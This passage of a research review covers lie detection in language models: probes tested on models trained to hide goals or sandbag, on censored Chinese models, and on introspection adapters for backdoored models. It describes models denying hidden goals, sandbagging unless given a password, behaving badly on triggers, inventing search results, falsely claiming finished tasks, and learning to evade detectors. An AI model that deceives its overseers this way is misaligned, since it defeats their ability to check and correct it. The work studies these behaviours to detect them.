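The method in the last column uses no probe, only how likely the model is to answer "no" rather than "yes" when asked whether it was truthful. Its median is 0.91, the same as the probe's. The models had learned to deny their goals, but apparently not to answer a follow-up question about the denial as convincingly. A model with more thorough concealment training might do better at both.

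The Bird Labs model provides the best evidence that the probe detects more than the wording of a denial. The model has a hidden goal only with enterprise customers. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free customers. The two system prompts differ only in the line that names the customer's tier.

The probe did little better than chance on the Maths Sandbagger. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model's belief about its hidden goal isn't active when someone asks about the goal without relevant context. When they had the model answer a maths question incorrectly earlier in the same conversation, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The wrong answer may have activated the belief, as they suggest, but it also put evidence against the model's denial into the transcript. That makes the denial more like the contextual falsehoods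 the probe was trained on.

### Why the newer probes did better

Model size can't explain the improvement, because both groups used Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. However, all four probe designs did worst on the smallest models in the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues.

The design of the probe explains much of the difference. In a comparison that used control questions like those of Cooney and colleagues, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Simple single-layer probes trained on FIBS scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The axial probe's more flexible design therefore accounts for at least 0.08 of the difference, and perhaps all of it. Any remainder, at most about 0.11, comes from the training data and other differences between the two studies.

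One of those other differences is that the axial probe read the denials with the model's reasoning still in place. The two Gender Secret models averaged 0.95 in this comparison but only 0.81 and 0.83 in the earlier table, where the researchers removed the reasoning and used different honest answers. The improvement is also uneven, since the axial probe did slightly worse than the Did-You-Lie probe on the Maths Sandbagger (0.70 against about 0.74).

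Adding training data seems to have helped more than varying it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this in a different setting, using probes to detect when AI agents act towards a hidden side task. Performance kept rising up to the full 153,000 training examples. But with the number of examples fixed at 15,000 or more, drawing them from more sources changed the mean AUROC by at most 0.015. Hopkins and colleagues likewise found that a wider mix of lies did not help.

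Labeling may also have affected the results. Unlike Cooney and colleagues, Hollinsworth and colleagues left out honest denials with suspicious reasoning. Leaving these out makes the labels more reliable and the test easier.

The choice of measure makes the two studies look further apart than they are. Cooney and colleagues' headline measure was balanced accuracy at a strict threshold, where the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.65. At a false positive rate of 2%, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of lies, a balanced accuracy of about 0.69. That threshold was set using each model's own honest answers, which an auditor would first have to collect. The newer probes are clearly better at ranking lies above honest answers, but at a strict threshold they would still miss most of the lies told by a typical model in this set.

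*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives another reason not to generalize from one result. It describes earlier research in which probes trained on instructed lies worked on one model fine-tuned to deceive but failed on another, whose reasoning and final answer diverged.

### Censored models as a more natural test

Chinese developers train their models to censor certain political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the situation of the Uyghur minority. The models often refuse to discuss these subjects, change the topic or state falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly. Casademunt and colleagues used this behaviour to test lie detectors on models that no researcher had trained to lie. They worked mainly with two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters.

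The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, then had the larger Qwen model answer each question five times. GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. A refusal scored 50 out of 100 and a false answer scored less, so picking the questions with the lowest scores favoured those that drew false answers. The researchers kept 100 questions, using 10 to adjust their methods and 90 for the test. To get the true answers, they asked GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these subjects, each question 20 times. They kept the facts that came up at least three times and that a Gemini model confirmed, which left more than 1,500.

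A model might answer such questions badly because it doesn't know the facts. The researchers therefore looked for ways to get the facts out of the models without supplying them. In one, they began the conversation with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions. In another, they fine-tuned the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China. In a third, they dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document in which a "Chinese AI" dodges the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it.

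These methods got the models to give more of the facts. In ten ordinary answers to each question, the smaller Qwen model gave 26% of the facts, and after honesty fine-tuning it gave 73%. The larger Qwen model went from 69% to 86% with the truthful examples, and DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable model, went from 26% to 92%. Since none of the methods supplied the missing facts, the models must already have known them.

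The researchers then tested lie detectors on ordinary answers from the two Qwen models. They counted an answer as truthful if it contradicted none of the facts, included more than half of them and scored above 50 for honesty. They counted an answer as untruthful if it included half of the facts or fewer and scored 50 or less. They left out answers on which these measures disagreed.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, larger model | Balanced accuracy, smaller model |
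|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini judges the answer | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| The model judges its answer as if another model wrote it | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| The same, after honesty fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| The model is asked directly about its last answer | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| The same, after honesty fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Activation probe | 0.71 | 0.83 |

A censored model could thus judge its own answers nearly as well as an uncensored model could, as long as the answers appeared to be someone else's. Casademunt and colleagues suggest, based on this result, that lie detection may be surprisingly easy. But their questions are about public facts, which a model can check.

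The researchers trained the probe only on simple facts stated under instructions to be accurate or inaccurate, so its signal carried over from instructed falsehoods to censorship. However, they chose its prompts and layer partly by its results on their ten practice questions about censored subjects. Its threshold carried over less well. They had set it to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests, but on the larger model it flagged 43% of the truthful answers and 86% of the untruthful ones. On the smaller model it flagged 3% of the truthful answers and 69% of the untruthful ones.

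Casademunt and colleagues call censorship a more natural test because the dishonesty comes from the training of a widely used model. They worry that a behaviour researchers train in may sit in one small part of a model and be easy to find for reasons that have nothing to do with lying. Censorship avoids that problem, but someone still decided what the model should say about Tiananmen Square. A censored model differs from a model organism in who made that decision and how much other training surrounded it.

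### Do censored models know that they are lying?

It is clearer that censored models know the truth they hide than that models trained to lie do. A censored model learned about Tiananmen Square in its original training, and the elicitation results show that it still has the information. A Gender Secret model has to learn its secret during the experiment, and it may not succeed.

A model can have information without believing it. A model trained on both Chinese state media and foreign newspapers will have learned two accounts of the same events and may not have settled on either. The document with the "Unbiased AI" might then show only that the model can predict what such a system would write. This objection applies less to the other two methods because neither involves naming a rival point of view.

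The doubt about reflexes is harder to dismiss. Filling the conversation with chat examples unrelated to truthfulness made the larger Qwen model more honest, as did fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a set of ordinary requests and answers. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that censorship training may lose its effect in longer conversations. Both changes would weaken a habit tied to a single question in the usual chat format, but they probably wouldn't make a model more honest if it had a settled aim of hiding the truth.

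The probe is the best evidence that a censored model draws on its knowledge of the truth when it gives a false answer. It reads the activations on the answer itself and could partly separate false answers from true ones, so the model seems to represent something about their falsehood while processing them. A model's later judgement of its own answer is weaker evidence, because the model could work out that the answer was false when asked to judge it, without having used that knowledge when answering. We can therefore be fairly certain that a censored model knows the truth, but less certain that this knowledge plays a part when it says something else.

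Hollinsworth and colleagues put the same 90 questions to five Qwen 3.5 models and Kimi K3, another large Chinese model. Their probes did much better than the one Casademunt and colleagues used. With a follow-up question, every probe design had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, which has 2 billion parameters. A threshold set on FIBS also worked well on the four larger Qwen models, where the axial probe caught at least 86% of the deceptive answers and flagged at most 4% of the honest ones.

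The labels probably account for some of this. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to contain a falsehood, and the researchers used only answers that scored above 90 or below 10. This excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers, including all the half-truths. The honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so a probe could score better by recognising the question. These results show that a probe can separate blatant falsehoods from plainly truthful answers in a developer's own model. A stricter test would compare true and false answers to the same question and include the answers in between.

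### Training on many different liars

Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on a wide range of model organisms. A detector trained on only one lying model may learn that model's peculiarities. If it is trained on hundreds of models that lie about different things, the peculiarities should cancel out, and the detector should learn what the lies have in common.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, applied this approach to a related task, getting fine-tuned models to describe their own hidden behaviour. They made 682 versions of Llama-3.3-70B in eight groups. Some sandbag unless given a password, some misbehave only after a trigger, and some have harmless quirks, such as bringing up tidal pools. The researchers then trained a single *introspection adapter*, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any of the models. When asked a general question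 about itself, a model with the adapter should describe what it had learned to do.

They tested an adapter trained on six of the groups on the 56 AuditBench models, which were not used in its training and had learned not to confess. An AI investigator with the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of its attempts, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter also partly worked on the Llama model that exploits the biases of reward models. With the adapter, that model admitted to 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but its answers never gave a high score as its goal.

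Variety in the training set seems to help most with behaviours that resemble something in it, which is also roughly what Hopkins and colleagues found for lies. In experiments on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, the share of correct descriptions on new behaviours from the training groups rose from 21% with one group to 64% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 2% with one group to 10% with five and then levelled off.

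The adapters also produce many false positives. When a model has none of the behaviours in the training set, the adapter tends to make it claim one of them. A lie detector trained in the same way might learn what fine-tuned models have in common instead of what lies do, especially since researchers make many of these models by training them on prompted responses.

That possibility matters most for dishonesty that nobody put there on purpose, because such dishonesty would already be in the model an auditor starts from. In a related test, Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as starting points and trained a new adapter on further versions of each. With the adapter, the models reported the original hidden behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added later. Without an adapter, they never reported it. So the adapter still worked on behaviour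 that was there from the start, but less than half as often as on behaviour added later.

### A model that lies for its own reasons

No test set yet contains lies that a highly capable model told to protect an aim its developers did not intend. Cooney and colleagues call this lack a central challenge, since anyone evaluating a detector has to guess how it would do on such lies. Smith and colleagues note that detectors trained on simple cases might well work on complex ones, as has often happened in machine learning, but argue that researchers need complex examples to find out. A detector that catches every strategic lie might miss reflexive ones, or the reverse.

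A few reports describe models being dishonest without being asked to. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that invented search results it knew the user could not check, and OpenAI's o3 claiming to have finished tasks it had not done. Testing a lie detector on such cases would still require establishing what the model believed and wanted. The late o3 checkpoint that broke its promises when it expected a reward comes closer to a suitable test case, because its developers had not trained it to lie. But the researchers had taught it what would be rewarded, and their experiment measured how often it was dishonest, not whether a detector could identify the dishonesty.

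A model with an aim of its own might also try to avoid being caught, and none of the models in these tests had been trained against a detector. Cooney and colleagues propose contests in which one team trains models to lie undetected and another tries to detect the lies. Such training would need care, because Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training a model against a lie detector can make it either more honest or better at evading the detector.

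The Bird Labs model's hidden goal depends on the customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that a dangerous aim could likewise appear only when a model takes on a certain persona. If an auditor questioned the model at any other time, its denial could be sincere, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.
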